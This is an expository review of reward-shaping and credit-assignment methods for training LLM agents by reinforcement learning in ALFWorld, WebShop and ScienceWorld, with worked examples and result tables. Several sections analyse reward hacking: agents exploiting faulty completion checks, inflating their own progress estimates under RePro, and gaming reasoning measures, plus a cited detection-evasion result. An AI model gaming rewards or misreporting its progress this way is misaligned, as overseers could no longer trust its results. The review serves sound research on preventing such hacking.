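1. The agent makes a group of attempts at one task from the same starting state, eight in their experiments. The program calculates each attempt's group-normalised advantage, $A^E$, as in GRPO.
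2. The program finds every state that occurs more than once in the group and collects the turns on which it occurred. One attempt can contribute several turns.
3. For each of these turns, the program calculates the discounted return from there to the end of the attempt, with $\gamma = 0.95$. Under a completion reward, this is 0 in a failed attempt and $0.95^n$ if the agent succeeds $n$ turns later.
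4. The program subtracts the mean return for that state and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a step advantage, $A^S$. The turn's final advantage is $A^E + \omega A^S$, where Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1.

Suppose four attempts at the apple task reach the dining table empty-handed and see the apple. In attempt 1, the agent takes the apple and finishes four turns later. In attempt 2, it takes the apple, never heats it and fails. In attempt 3, it walks to a cabinet, comes straight back, takes the apple and finishes. In attempt 4, it walks to a cabinet, never returns and fails. Attempt 3 is in this shared state twice, so there are five turns to compare.

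| Attempt and action at the table | Discounted return | $A^E$ | $A^S$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: takes the apple | 0.81 | +1.00 | +0.88 | +1.88 |
| 2: takes the apple | 0 | −1.00 | −1.22 | −2.22 |
| 3: walks to a cabinet | 0.74 | +1.00 | +0.68 | +1.68 |
| 3: takes the apple after returning | 0.81 | +1.00 | +0.88 | +1.88 |
| 4: walks to a cabinet | 0 | −1.00 | −1.22 | −2.22 |

GRPO gives both of attempt 3's actions the same credit, whereas GiGPO gives less to the detour. Averaged over the turns in the table, GiGPO gives taking the apple an advantage of +0.51 and walking away −0.27. Under GRPO the averages would be +0.33 and 0, so GiGPO separates the two actions more clearly.

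GiGPO still penalizes the correct action in attempt 2, and by more than before. Under a completion reward, no turn in a failed attempt can have a positive step advantage, because a return of 0 is the lowest possible. GiGPO improves the average credit for an action but can still assign the wrong credit to any single turn.

With GiGPO, too, an agent cannot learn from a completion reward when every attempt fails, because all the returns are 0. When every attempt succeeds, the attempt-level advantages are 0 but the discounted returns still differ, so the agent still learns from these groups, as it would not under GRPO, but only to finish sooner.

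### What GiGPO gains and what it optimises

Feng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models in ALFWorld and WebShop, with three runs per method. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

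The calculation took about half a second of a six-minute training step, or 0.15%. (Feng and colleagues give the figure as under 0.002%, apparently because they printed a fraction as a percentage.) Other researchers have found similar gains from GiGPO. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 500-step ALFWorld runs of a seven-billion-parameter model in which only the method of calculating the advantage differed. GiGPO beat GRPO and RLOO in every comparison, by 9.7 to 23.4 points.

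More than 65% of the groups of matching states in ALFWorld contained at least two turns, so the method could usually compare turns within a group. Early in training, over 20% contained ten or more, because the untrained agent kept repeating itself. By step 140, most contained six to eight, which suggests that all eight attempts followed much the same route.

The experiments rewarded completion but also penalised invalid actions. Success added 10 to the reward, and each invalid action subtracted 0.1. When all eight attempts in a group failed, their rewards differed only by the number of invalid actions, and normalisation scaled these small differences up to the size of those between success and failure. This probably helped the weaker model learn which commands work. GRPO used the same rewards, so the penalty does not explain GiGPO's lead.

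GiGPO's step advantage favours speed, so the best policy under GiGPO is not always the one that completes the most tasks. In the earlier example, one agent succeeds 95% of the time in 28 turns and another succeeds 90% of the time in ten. The attempt-level advantage favours the methodical agent by five points, but its discounted return from the first turn averages 0.24, against 0.57 for the quick one. Many people would also prefer the quick agent, so this may be an improvement, but the designers have added that preference through $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would remove it, along with the difference between the detour and the correct action in attempt 3.

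GiGPO adds no new reward, and looping lowers the agent's return, so any hacking would come from the original reward. If the completion check accepts a bad final state, GiGPO will be more efficient than GRPO at identifying the actions that lead there. In Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, GiGPO did not stop agents from exploiting a flawed reward.

Matching states can also go wrong when the agent sees only part of the world. Two agents may stand at the same fridge and read the same observation, though one holds a hot apple and the other a cold one. If the program matches turns by observation, it will compare their identical "put" commands and attribute the difference in outcome to chance at the fridge, when an earlier turn caused it.

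### Giving less weight to luck

Attempt 2 failed because the agent forgot to heat the apple, which has nothing to do with how it picked the apple up. *AdaStep* estimates how much of the variation in returns at a state comes from the choice of action and how much from what happened afterwards. It then multiplies the step advantage by the share that comes from the action:

$$w(s) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid s,a)]}$$

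$Q(s,a)$ is the average return after action $a$ in state $s$. The numerator measures how much these averages differ between actions, and the added term in the denominator measures how much returns vary among turns with the same action. If the returns at a state are independent, the formula gives the weight that minimizes the mean squared error of the estimated step advantages. Returns are not independent when the same attempt visits a state twice, because the outcomes of the two visits are linked.

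In the apple example, returns vary by 0.007 between the two actions and by 0.142 within them, so the weight is about 0.05. The correct action in attempt 2 then has an advantage of −1.06 instead of −2.22. It is still wrongly penalized, but hardly more than under GRPO. A small weight is reasonable with data from only five turns.

A WebShop task shows the same effect in real training. Two attempts chose the correct flavour of meat snack from the same page, but one finished in 8 steps and the other went back to browse and took 23. GiGPO gave the correct click an advantage of +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one. AdaStep changed these to +1.07 and +0.35. In an ALFWorld task that required a cooled pot, the agent cleaned the pot in four turns, which did not help. One of those attempts happened to succeed, and GiGPO gave its cleaning step an advantage of +4.13. AdaStep reduced this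 to +0.86, so the useless step still received some credit.

With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, AdaStep raised GiGPO's success rate from 92.7% to 97.7% on seen ALFWorld tasks and from 89.1% to 93.3% on unseen ones. HGPO, another extension of GiGPO, scored 93.2% on the unseen tasks, almost the same as AdaStep. In ScienceWorld, AdaStep's gain over GiGPO ranged from half a point for the seven-billion-parameter model to nine points for a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

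One result doesn't fit the theory well. The program can estimate the weight only for states with at least two different actions and at least two returns for each. If every attempt took the same action in a state, there are no actions to compare, so the formula implies a weight of zero. But when the researchers tried several default weights for all the states without an estimate, full weight worked best, with 97.6% success in ALFWorld against 92.2% for zero weight. Some of the benefit of step advantages may therefore come from rewarding speed, or from states with too few repetitions to measure, rather than from telling good actions from bad ones.

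AdaStep adds no reward. Because its weight never exceeds 1, it can only reduce the incentive to finish quickly that GiGPO introduces. It is as vulnerable as GiGPO to a faulty completion check.

### Exploring with one reward and training on another

A dense reward can lead an agent to successes it would not have found by itself, even if the reward is a poor guide to what counts as success. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses dense rewards only to find such successes. Each cycle first trains a temporary copy of the current agent, A, for three steps on a dense reward. The resulting agent, B, then attempts tasks, and the program replaces the dense rewards on those attempts with outcome rewards and stores them. The program then trains A itself for three steps on outcome rewards alone. Seven eighths of the data for these steps come from A's own attempts and the rest from B's stored attempts,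 starting with those that have the highest reward.

The dense reward came from a three-billion-parameter Llama model that scored each turn between −1 and 1. It was trained to make the scores in an attempt add up to the outcome reward. To test how reliable the scorer was, Liu and colleagues trained a model in WebShop on these scores alone. The success rate rose and then fell while the dense reward kept rising, the same pattern Choudhury found in ALFWorld.

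The swap raised average success for every algorithm and model they tried.

| Algorithm and model | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1.5B | 69.0 → 74.7 | 65.1 → 70.6 |
| PPO, 1.5B | 68.0 → 76.6 | 57.3 → 69.3 |
| GiGPO, 1.5B | 88.8 → 90.4 | 67.4 → 75.3 |
| GRPO, 7B | 78.4 → 80.2 | 68.5 → 75.0 |
| PPO, 7B | 80.7 → 83.1 | 70.6 → 74.0 |
| GiGPO, 7B | 92.4 → 95.3 | 75.3 → 77.3 |

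Several of these gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also counts only A's training steps and leaves out the computation RSPO used to train B and collect its attempts. When B trained on outcome rewards instead of dense ones, with everything else unchanged, the smaller GRPO model scored 64.1% in WebShop, about the same as without RSPO. The dense reward therefore seems to have helped in a way that extra training alone did not. By the end of training, GRPO's agent also revisited identical states almost twice as often as RSPO's.

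The choice of stored attempts mattered even more. Picking them at random reduced WebShop success to 12.8%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to B's many early failures.

Completion remains the goal for the final agent, provided the outcome reward is a completion reward. If B learns to collect dense reward without doing the task, its attempts score 0 after the swap and rarely enter A's training, so the harm is wasted exploration. The swap does not prevent hacking of the completion check. An agent that explores more widely is more likely to stumble on a final state that the check wrongly accepts, and RSPO would then store that attempt as a success and train A on it.

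### Bonuses that require success

Designers can also keep a bonus in the final reward but give it only when the agent succeeds. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, did this with mathematical problems, which the model answered in a single turn. To encourage the model to try different methods, they added a bonus for solutions that differed from its other solutions to the same problem. When all answers could earn the bonus, the model's answers differed by growing ever longer, and its accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but not the loss of accuracy. Giving the bonus only for correct answers avoided both problems. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 43.1% over six sets of mathematical problems, compared with 40.7% for a version of GRPO without the bonus.

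Hu and colleagues present the bonus as potential-based shaping and conclude that the best policy stays the same. The guarantee does not apply, because their potential is not zero at the end and a finished answer keeps its bonus. The condition on success nevertheless limits the damage. Suppose success earns 1 plus a bonus of at most $B$, and failure earns 0. An agent with success rate $p$ then averages at most $p(1+B)$. If the most reliable agent has a success rate of $p^*$, it averages at least $p^*$ even without any bonus. The best policy under the combined reward must therefore satisfy

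$$p \ge \frac{p^*}{1+B}.$$

If an agent receives the bonus only when it succeeds, and the bonus is at most 0.1, it could give up at most about 9% of its successes for the bonus. There is no such limit on hard tasks if the agent can also receive the bonus when it fails. For example, if the most reliable agent succeeds 5% of the time, an agent that always collects 0.1 and never succeeds earns more than one that aims only for success.

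The limit depends on capping the bonus. In the earlier example, which gave 0.1 for every "take" command, the agent that looped before finishing would still earn 2.2 even if the bonus required success, because it does finish the task.

*LexiHorizon* (2026) applies both restrictions to an agent that answers questions by searching over many turns. It multiplies the bonus for tool calls by the reward for the answer, so a worthless answer earns no bonus, and it stops increasing the bonus after 30 calls. An agent that could answer correctly after five searches can still earn a larger bonus by making 25 more, though the reward also penalizes repetitive attempts. A language model judges the answers, so the first restriction depends on that model's accuracy.

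Group-normalised advantages weaken the protection late in training. When every attempt in a group succeeds, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation scales up those differences however small the bonus is. An agent that nearly always succeeds would therefore learn mostly from the bonus. Hu and colleagues reduce the bonus's weight as training goes on, but this has no effect in such a group until the weight reaches zero. A designer could avoid the problem by not dividing by the standard deviation.

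### Judging progress in hindsight

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, have the agent produce its own dense signal. On every turn, it estimates what percentage of the task is complete. After the attempt, it reads the full record, including whether it succeeded, and estimates its progress again for each turn. These later estimates should be better because the agent knows the outcome. In a preliminary WebShop test, asking GPT-5.1 to judge its progress as it went lowered its success rate from 42.8% to 36.3%, while showing it examples judged in hindsight raised the rate to 47.3%.

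The method, RePro, begins with supervised training on successful attempts, for which DeepSeek-V4 wrote the hindsight estimates. Reinforcement learning then adds several terms to the environment's reward. The main term, $\beta(p_{t+1} - p_t)$, rewards each rise in the hindsight estimate and penalizes each fall. Others reward agreement between the two sets of estimates, valid formatting, and estimates that start at 0 and end at 100% when the agent succeeds. Training uses GiGPO's two-part advantage.

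| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B (%) | ALFWorld, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 84.4 | 90.1 |
| GiGPO with a prompt to estimate progress | 78.5 | 91.4 |
| Same, plus a format penalty | 88.1 | 97.8 |
| Same prompt, with the progress level as the reward for each turn | 65.6 | 96.6 |
| RePro | 96.0 | 97.5 |

These are averages over the late stage of training. For the larger model, a simple format penalty did as well as the full RePro method. For the smaller one, RePro was clearly better, and rewarding the level of progress noticeably hurt performance. An agent rewarded for its level of progress on every turn gains by staying in a nearly finished state, just as one rewarded for holding a hot apple gains by not putting it down. Rewarding changes in progress removes that incentive. Ma and colleagues do not show that the smaller model stalled, so this explanation is a guess.

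The initial supervised training accounts for much of RePro's gain over GiGPO in WebShop. The smallest model's best score was 68.0% with GiGPO, 75.0% with supervised training followed by GiGPO, and 81.6% with RePro. The two larger models showed a similar pattern.

RePro gives the agent more ways to gain reward without completing the task than the other methods described here. The rewards for changes in progress add up to $\beta(p_T - p_1)$, where $p_1$ and $p_T$ are the agent's own first and last estimates. The agent could rate its failures as nearly finished and earn the reward for agreement by writing the same numbers twice. The best policy under the full reward is therefore the best at completing tasks only if the reward for success is large enough to outweigh these terms, or if the agent can collect them equally well whatever it does.

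Ma and colleagues' measurements suggest that the agents did not simply inflate their estimates. In WebShop, the seven-billion-parameter model's hindsight estimates were on average 19 points higher in successful attempts than in failed ones at the same step. They also fell on 20% of steps in failed attempts and almost never in successful ones. The smallest model's gap was only six points, so its estimates were much less informative about success. Longer training could still teach an agent to inflate its estimates, and a rise in the progress reward for failed attempts would be a useful warning sign.

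### ALFWorld in late 2026

By late 2026, several unrelated methods had completed more than 95% of ALFWorld tasks. *Act More, Decide Less* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest scores for a trained agent. Yang, Jin and colleagues turn successful attempts into short programs and use these programs to teach the agent when it can safely issue several commands at once. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) combines a training curriculum with a new way of assigning credit.

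| Agent | Seen tasks (%) | Unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Act More, Decide Less*, Qwen3-4B | 99.2 | 96.9 |
| Embodied Planner-R1, Qwen2.5-7B (2025) | 99.3 | 96.3 |
| *AdaStep*, Qwen2.5-7B | 97.7 | 93.3 |
| GLM-5.2, prompted without further training | 96.4 | 95.1 |

*Depth Before Breadth* reports a single figure, 96.1%, for its seven-billion-parameter agent. GLM-5.2, a much larger model, needs only the ordinary prompt with thoughts and actions.

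Fei and colleagues' 2025 agent, which learned from whole-attempt completion rewards, matches the best of these. Yet GRPO, which is almost the same method, scores only about 80% when other researchers use it as a baseline for the same model. Fei and colleagues used about 64,000 attempts, compared with 19,200 in Feng and colleagues' experiments, but the gap between GRPO and GiGPO persisted in the 500-step runs, so the amount of training probably doesn't explain everything. Memory may matter more, because Feng and colleagues' agent was given only its two most recent observations and actions, which could easily leave out cabinets it had already searched. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists GiGPO at 90.8% in the original setup and 95.6% in an updated one with a history of four turns. That difference is as large as AdaStep's gain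 over GiGPO.

Comparing scores across papers is a poor way to rank methods. With Qwen3-4B, GiGPO completes 83.1% of unseen tasks in *AdaStep* but only 72.7% in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Even within one setup, ALFWorld no longer separates the strongest agents. If an agent's true success rate is 95%, its score on 134 unseen tasks has a standard deviation of about two points, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one agent is better. The benchmark still shows which methods learn well with small models, short histories or few attempts, and GiGPO's lead over GRPO under those conditions is too large and consistent to dismiss.

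Researchers can learn more from the benchmark by comparing agents task by task. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) counts the attempts that only one of its agents completed and finds more than three times as many for its own method as for GiGPO. ScienceWorld also leaves more room for improvement. Yang and colleagues excluded its longest tasks, and their agent still completed only 67.2% of seen tasks and 61.7% of unseen ones, nearly twice GiGPO's rate. In *AdaStep*'s tests, GLM-5.2 completed 82.0% of tasks without training in the environment, while the four-billion-parameter agent trained with AdaStep completed about 49%.

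## Whether completion training produces sound reasoning and efficient plans

An agent that works out where the apple must be gets the same completion reward of 1 as an agent that finds it after opening every cabinet twice. Fei and colleagues nevertheless argue that completion training leads to real understanding of the environment. A successful attempt can lack four things we would expect from an agent with such understanding, and researchers measure each differently.

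| What may be missing | Usual measure | Weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that guides the action | Cut the reasoning short and see whether the answer changes | The score is low if the model settles the question early |
| Economy | Turns per attempt, or the share of turns that reveal nothing new | Average turns can fall just because the agent fails less often |
| Recovery from mistakes | How often a valid action follows a rejected one | The next action can be valid but useless |
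| Transfer | Success in rooms or types of task left out of training | New rooms can share the regularities of the old ones |

### Reasoning that has no effect on the answer

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. The models answered each puzzle in a single reply, so the results apply only indirectly to household agents.

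Their first measure is the causal importance of the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it gave after the full reasoning. The score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k,\, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. A score of 0 means that the model would have given the same answer with no reasoning at all. The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could follow the reasoning. They delete the answer from the text and ask GPT-4o-mini to supply it, once with the question in view and once without. The reasoning is sufficient if both replies agree.

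In the three-billion-parameter model, causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In geometry, for example, the model learned to write out slopes and intersections that led to its answer, but on matrix puzzles its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Where both scores ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better.

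The first measure can be too harsh on a model that quickly works out the answer and then checks it at length, because that model would score much like one that ignores its own reasoning. Suppose the model gives its final answer a probability of 0.1 at first and 0.9 by the end. If the jump comes halfway through, the score is 0.27 bits, but if it comes after the first tenth, the score is only 0.05 bits.

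Other evidence is more favourable to outcome rewards. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that training with these rewards made reasoning more correct from an early stage, on tasks that included mathematics. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' results, because reasoning can be correct without influencing the answer, and some tasks are hard to do without intermediate steps.

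ALFWorld probably has more in common with the geometry puzzles. The agent needs a record of what it has done, and Yao and colleagues' prompted agent did much better with thoughts than without. Fei and colleagues' model also gained 67 points on ALFWorld, more than the gain at which reasoning improved in the puzzles. But they did not test whether cutting the model's thoughts short changed its actions, so it is unknown how much those thoughts mattered.

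Agents that work from images can do worse. *GTR* describes training vision-language models, which take both images and text, on card games and ALFWorld tasks with rewards based only on the results of actions. The models' thoughts soon became less varied and stopped matching the situation, and invalid actions followed. Fei and colleagues instead saw invalid actions decrease, perhaps because their agent reads a text description of the room.

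### Answering before the evidence is in

An agent can also reason correctly and then act against its own conclusion. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with visual puzzles in which an agent gathers evidence and decides when to answer. In one puzzle, an object is under one of four cups. Before each action, the agent writes down which cups could still hide the object. If it has lifted two cups without finding the object, it should lift another.

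Untrained agents sometimes answered even when the evidence was insufficient and their own statements still named several possibilities. They did so on 3% to 68% of such turns, depending on the model and benchmark. Training with a reward for the final answer lowered average accuracy with both GRPO and PPO.

This is surprising, because the best policy under such a reward is usually to check before guessing. A guess between two cups is right half the time, but lifting one first reveals the answer. Sin and colleagues' outcome reward shrinks as turns pass, but it would have to fall by more than half in a single turn for guessing to be better. The problem is more likely to be credit assignment. If two attempts make the same lifts and then guess differently, GRPO reinforces the lifts in the attempt that guessed correctly and discourages them in the other.

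Lucky guesses help less in ALFWorld, because an agent that guesses where the apple is must still bring it to the fridge to earn the reward. ScienceWorld's conductivity task is more like the cups example. An agent that put the fork in one of two answer boxes without building a circuit could be right half the time, or more often if it already knew that metal conducts. Unless the completion check also required the agent to test the fork, training would reinforce skipping the experiment.

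### Turn counts and loops

Average turns in Fei and colleagues' ScienceWorld results fell from about 20 to 12.5, but part of that fall would have happened even if successful plans had not become shorter. If successes always took 12 turns and failures 22, raising the success rate from 20% to 80% would by itself lower the average from 20 to 14. The near-disappearance of invalid actions is better evidence of efficiency. A low count can also accompany worse results. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), one ScienceWorld agent built on a Llama model averaged 17.5 actions but solved fewer tasks than another that averaged 19.1. Comparing turns only on tasks that both agents complete would avoid this problem.

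Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RLVMR*, argue that rewarding only final success often reinforces inefficient paths, because the agent learns to find solutions without learning to reason coherently. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of this in ALFWorld, in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. They trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO on the same games. One copy lost a fortieth of the success reward whenever an observation repeated an earlier one from the same attempt. After 100 training steps, both copies played the same 128 games in unseen rooms, with up to 50 turns per game.

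| Result in unseen rooms | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Turns that repeated an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Moves to a place already visited | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Rejected actions after the first, per attempt | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Rejected actions followed by a valid one | 50.8% | 64.2% |

In one of these games, both agents picked up a mug they had to cool. The agent trained without the penalty then kept trying to go to where it already was, and got the reply "Nothing happens" until its turns ran out. The other agent went to the fridge and finished in eight steps.

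These figures come from a single run of each kind, early in training. The agent without the penalty had made about 10,000 attempts, roughly a sixth as many as Fei and colleagues' agent, and was already improving. Between steps 25 and 100, the share of repeated observations in its training attempts fell from 70% to 57%, and the average attempt shortened from 47 turns to 38.5. However, its tendency to return to places it had already visited did not weaken.

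Loops become rarer with longer training but remain common in failed attempts. When Dupty and colleagues trained a GiGPO agent without the penalty, only 17% of its observations in seen rooms were repeats, but the figure rose to 72% in its failed attempts. The fully trained agent with the penalty failed by exploring new places until it ran out of turns, and only 27% of its observations in failed attempts were repeats. It was less consistently better at recovering from mistakes. In unseen rooms, it followed a rejected action with a valid one 65% of the time, compared with 78% for the GiGPO agent, though each agent had fewer than 80 rejected actions.

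The paper's most striking comparison is less reliable. It reports a repetition rate of 45% for GiGPO and 12% for the new method, with GiGPO's attempts averaging 32 turns. Elsewhere, the paper reports that GiGPO averages 14.7 turns in seen rooms and 17.4 in unseen ones. The 45% figure also counts repeated actions, which could explain a higher repetition rate but not attempts about twice as long.

It is also uncertain whether the reward causes the loops. *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (2025) attributes them to the similarity of the training examples. An agent reads nearly the same text from one turn to the next, so an update meant for one turn also changes what the agent does on the other. The success of Dupty and colleagues' penalty does not show which explanation is right, because a penalty on repetition could reduce loops whatever their cause.

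### New rooms and new types of task

Fei and colleagues' agent lost only about three points in ALFWorld's unseen rooms, and Dupty and colleagues' agent without the penalty lost about five. Completion training therefore does more than teach an agent the layout of particular rooms. But the unseen rooms contain the same six task types as the training rooms.

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four of the task types and left out the other two. They used either ordinary reinforcement learning or their own method, LaMer.

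| Task type | Prompting only (%) | Ordinary reinforcement learning (%) | LaMer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat an object (in training) | 44.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| Clean an object (in training) | 48.4 | 67.9 | 90.2 |
| Cool an object (left out) | 42.8 | 58.1 | 81.0 |
| Place two objects (left out) | 21.2 | 36.0 | 50.2 |

Cooling an apple takes almost the same steps as heating one, using the fridge instead of the microwave, and the untrained model was about equally good at both. Ordinary training added 42 points on heating, which the agent had practised, and 15 on cooling, which it had not. Some of what the agent learned was general, but most of the gain on heating depended on practising that type of task.

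LaMer improved transfer without adding a reward for intermediate steps. The agent makes up to three attempts at the same task and writes a reflection after each failure. Training gives an early attempt some credit for success in later ones, so a failure that reveals something useful can still earn reward. This directly trains the agent to recover from a failed attempt. In Minesweeper, a GiGPO agent won 52% of games on its first try and 55% within three tries, while LaMer's agent won 44% on its first try and 74% within three. The ALFWorld comparison doesn't specify the number of tries, so part of LaMer's lead there may come from extra tries. Training also took about twice as long, because the attempts must run one after another.

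### What the CD example shows

Fei and colleagues' most direct evidence of understanding is that their agent expects CDs on dining tables, where ALFWorld often puts them. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the agent's stated knowledge changed with the wording of the task. When its task was to put a CD on a side table, it wrote that CDs are commonly found on the dining table and in drawers. When asked where a CD was most likely to be, it named the dining table and a side table.

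The agent also didn't answer the question. It went to the dining table to look for a CD, as it would in an ordinary task. This fits an agent that has learned where to start searching for CDs, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can use this knowledge for other purposes.

The imitation-trained model made the same first move, although its written thought was only that it should look around the room. A model can evidently learn this habit without stating a reason for it, so the reason in Embodied Planner-R1's thought may not have caused its choice. One simple test, based on Yu and colleagues' first measure, is to delete the sentence about CDs and see whether the agent still goes to the dining table. Repeating this for many objects, and comparing the agent's predicted locations with how often ALFWorld puts each object in each place, would show how much the agent has learned. Even a perfect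 match would show only that it had learned where this one simulator tends to put things.

### Rewards for better reasoning

Several researchers reward sound reasoning and efficient plans directly, which could give the agent something new to exploit. In RLVMR, the agent labels its thoughts as planning, exploration or reflection, and fixed rules reward labelled steps that help to solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained this way took fewer redundant actions and recovered better from errors, and that a seven-billion-parameter model succeeded on 83.6% of the hardest set of unseen tasks. The risk depends on how accurately the rules identify helpful steps. If a rule rewarded every "exploration" step that reached a new place, an agent could earn the reward by visiting rooms irrelevant to its task.

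Meng (2026) argues in *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* that most existing process rewards give credit for steps that look like reflection or checking without testing whether those steps contribute to success. Meng's method estimates that contribution by intervening on the step. Its measured hacking rate was 3.9%, compared with 7.2% for a baseline that had the same information. Human auditors confirmed the improvement, putting the rates at 4.6% and 8.1%. The improvement is fragile, however, because deliberate attempts to evade detection raised the new method's rate to 7.1%.

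*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding only intermediate steps that can be verified, so that a failed attempt still earns credit for its correct decisions. This avoids the weaknesses of a learned scorer, but the agent could still exploit a badly written verification rule.

Yu and colleagues added their two measures to the reward and improved both without losing accuracy. But an agent could exploit these measures too, raising causal importance by filling most of its reasoning with irrelevant text and settling the answer in the last few words. It could raise sufficiency by writing the answer in a different form, since the program deletes only exact matches. Their other remedy carries less risk because it adds nothing to the reward. They first trained the model on a small set of good reasoning examples, and both measures then rose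 during ordinary outcome-reward training.

Dupty and colleagues' penalty is hard to exploit by looping because it never adds to an agent's reward. Like a penalty per turn, it could still encourage quitting in Fei and colleagues' setup. An attempt that fails after 50 turns with 36 repeated observations receives a penalty equal to 0.9 of the success reward. If a success with three repeats earns 0.925 of that reward, trying is better than stopping at once only when the chance of success is above about 49%.

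Of these remedies, Sin and colleagues' is the best protected against reward hacking. Their simulator has the rules of the puzzle, so it can calculate exactly which answers are still consistent with the evidence. When two cups are left, lifting one scores 0 and naming one scores about −7, even if the guess is right. The calculation does not use what the agent writes about its beliefs, so the agent gains nothing by claiming to be certain or uncertain. Training also compares alternative actions at the same point in an attempt, so the agent cannot accumulate reward by taking extra turns.

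This training raised performance by 17.1% on average across three models and three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the share of attempts in which the agent answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51%. After training, the agent answered against its own stated belief on at most 2.2% of the turns where it could have done so. It learned when to stop searching, but it did not get better at choosing informative steps, and with the same evidence its answers were no more accurate than before.

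Applying the method to ALFWorld would require knowing how likely each object is to be in each place. Designers could calculate this from the simulator's rooms, and the agent would probably search more efficiently. But it would also learn the simulator's object placements, such as CDs on dining tables, even more directly than it does from a completion reward.
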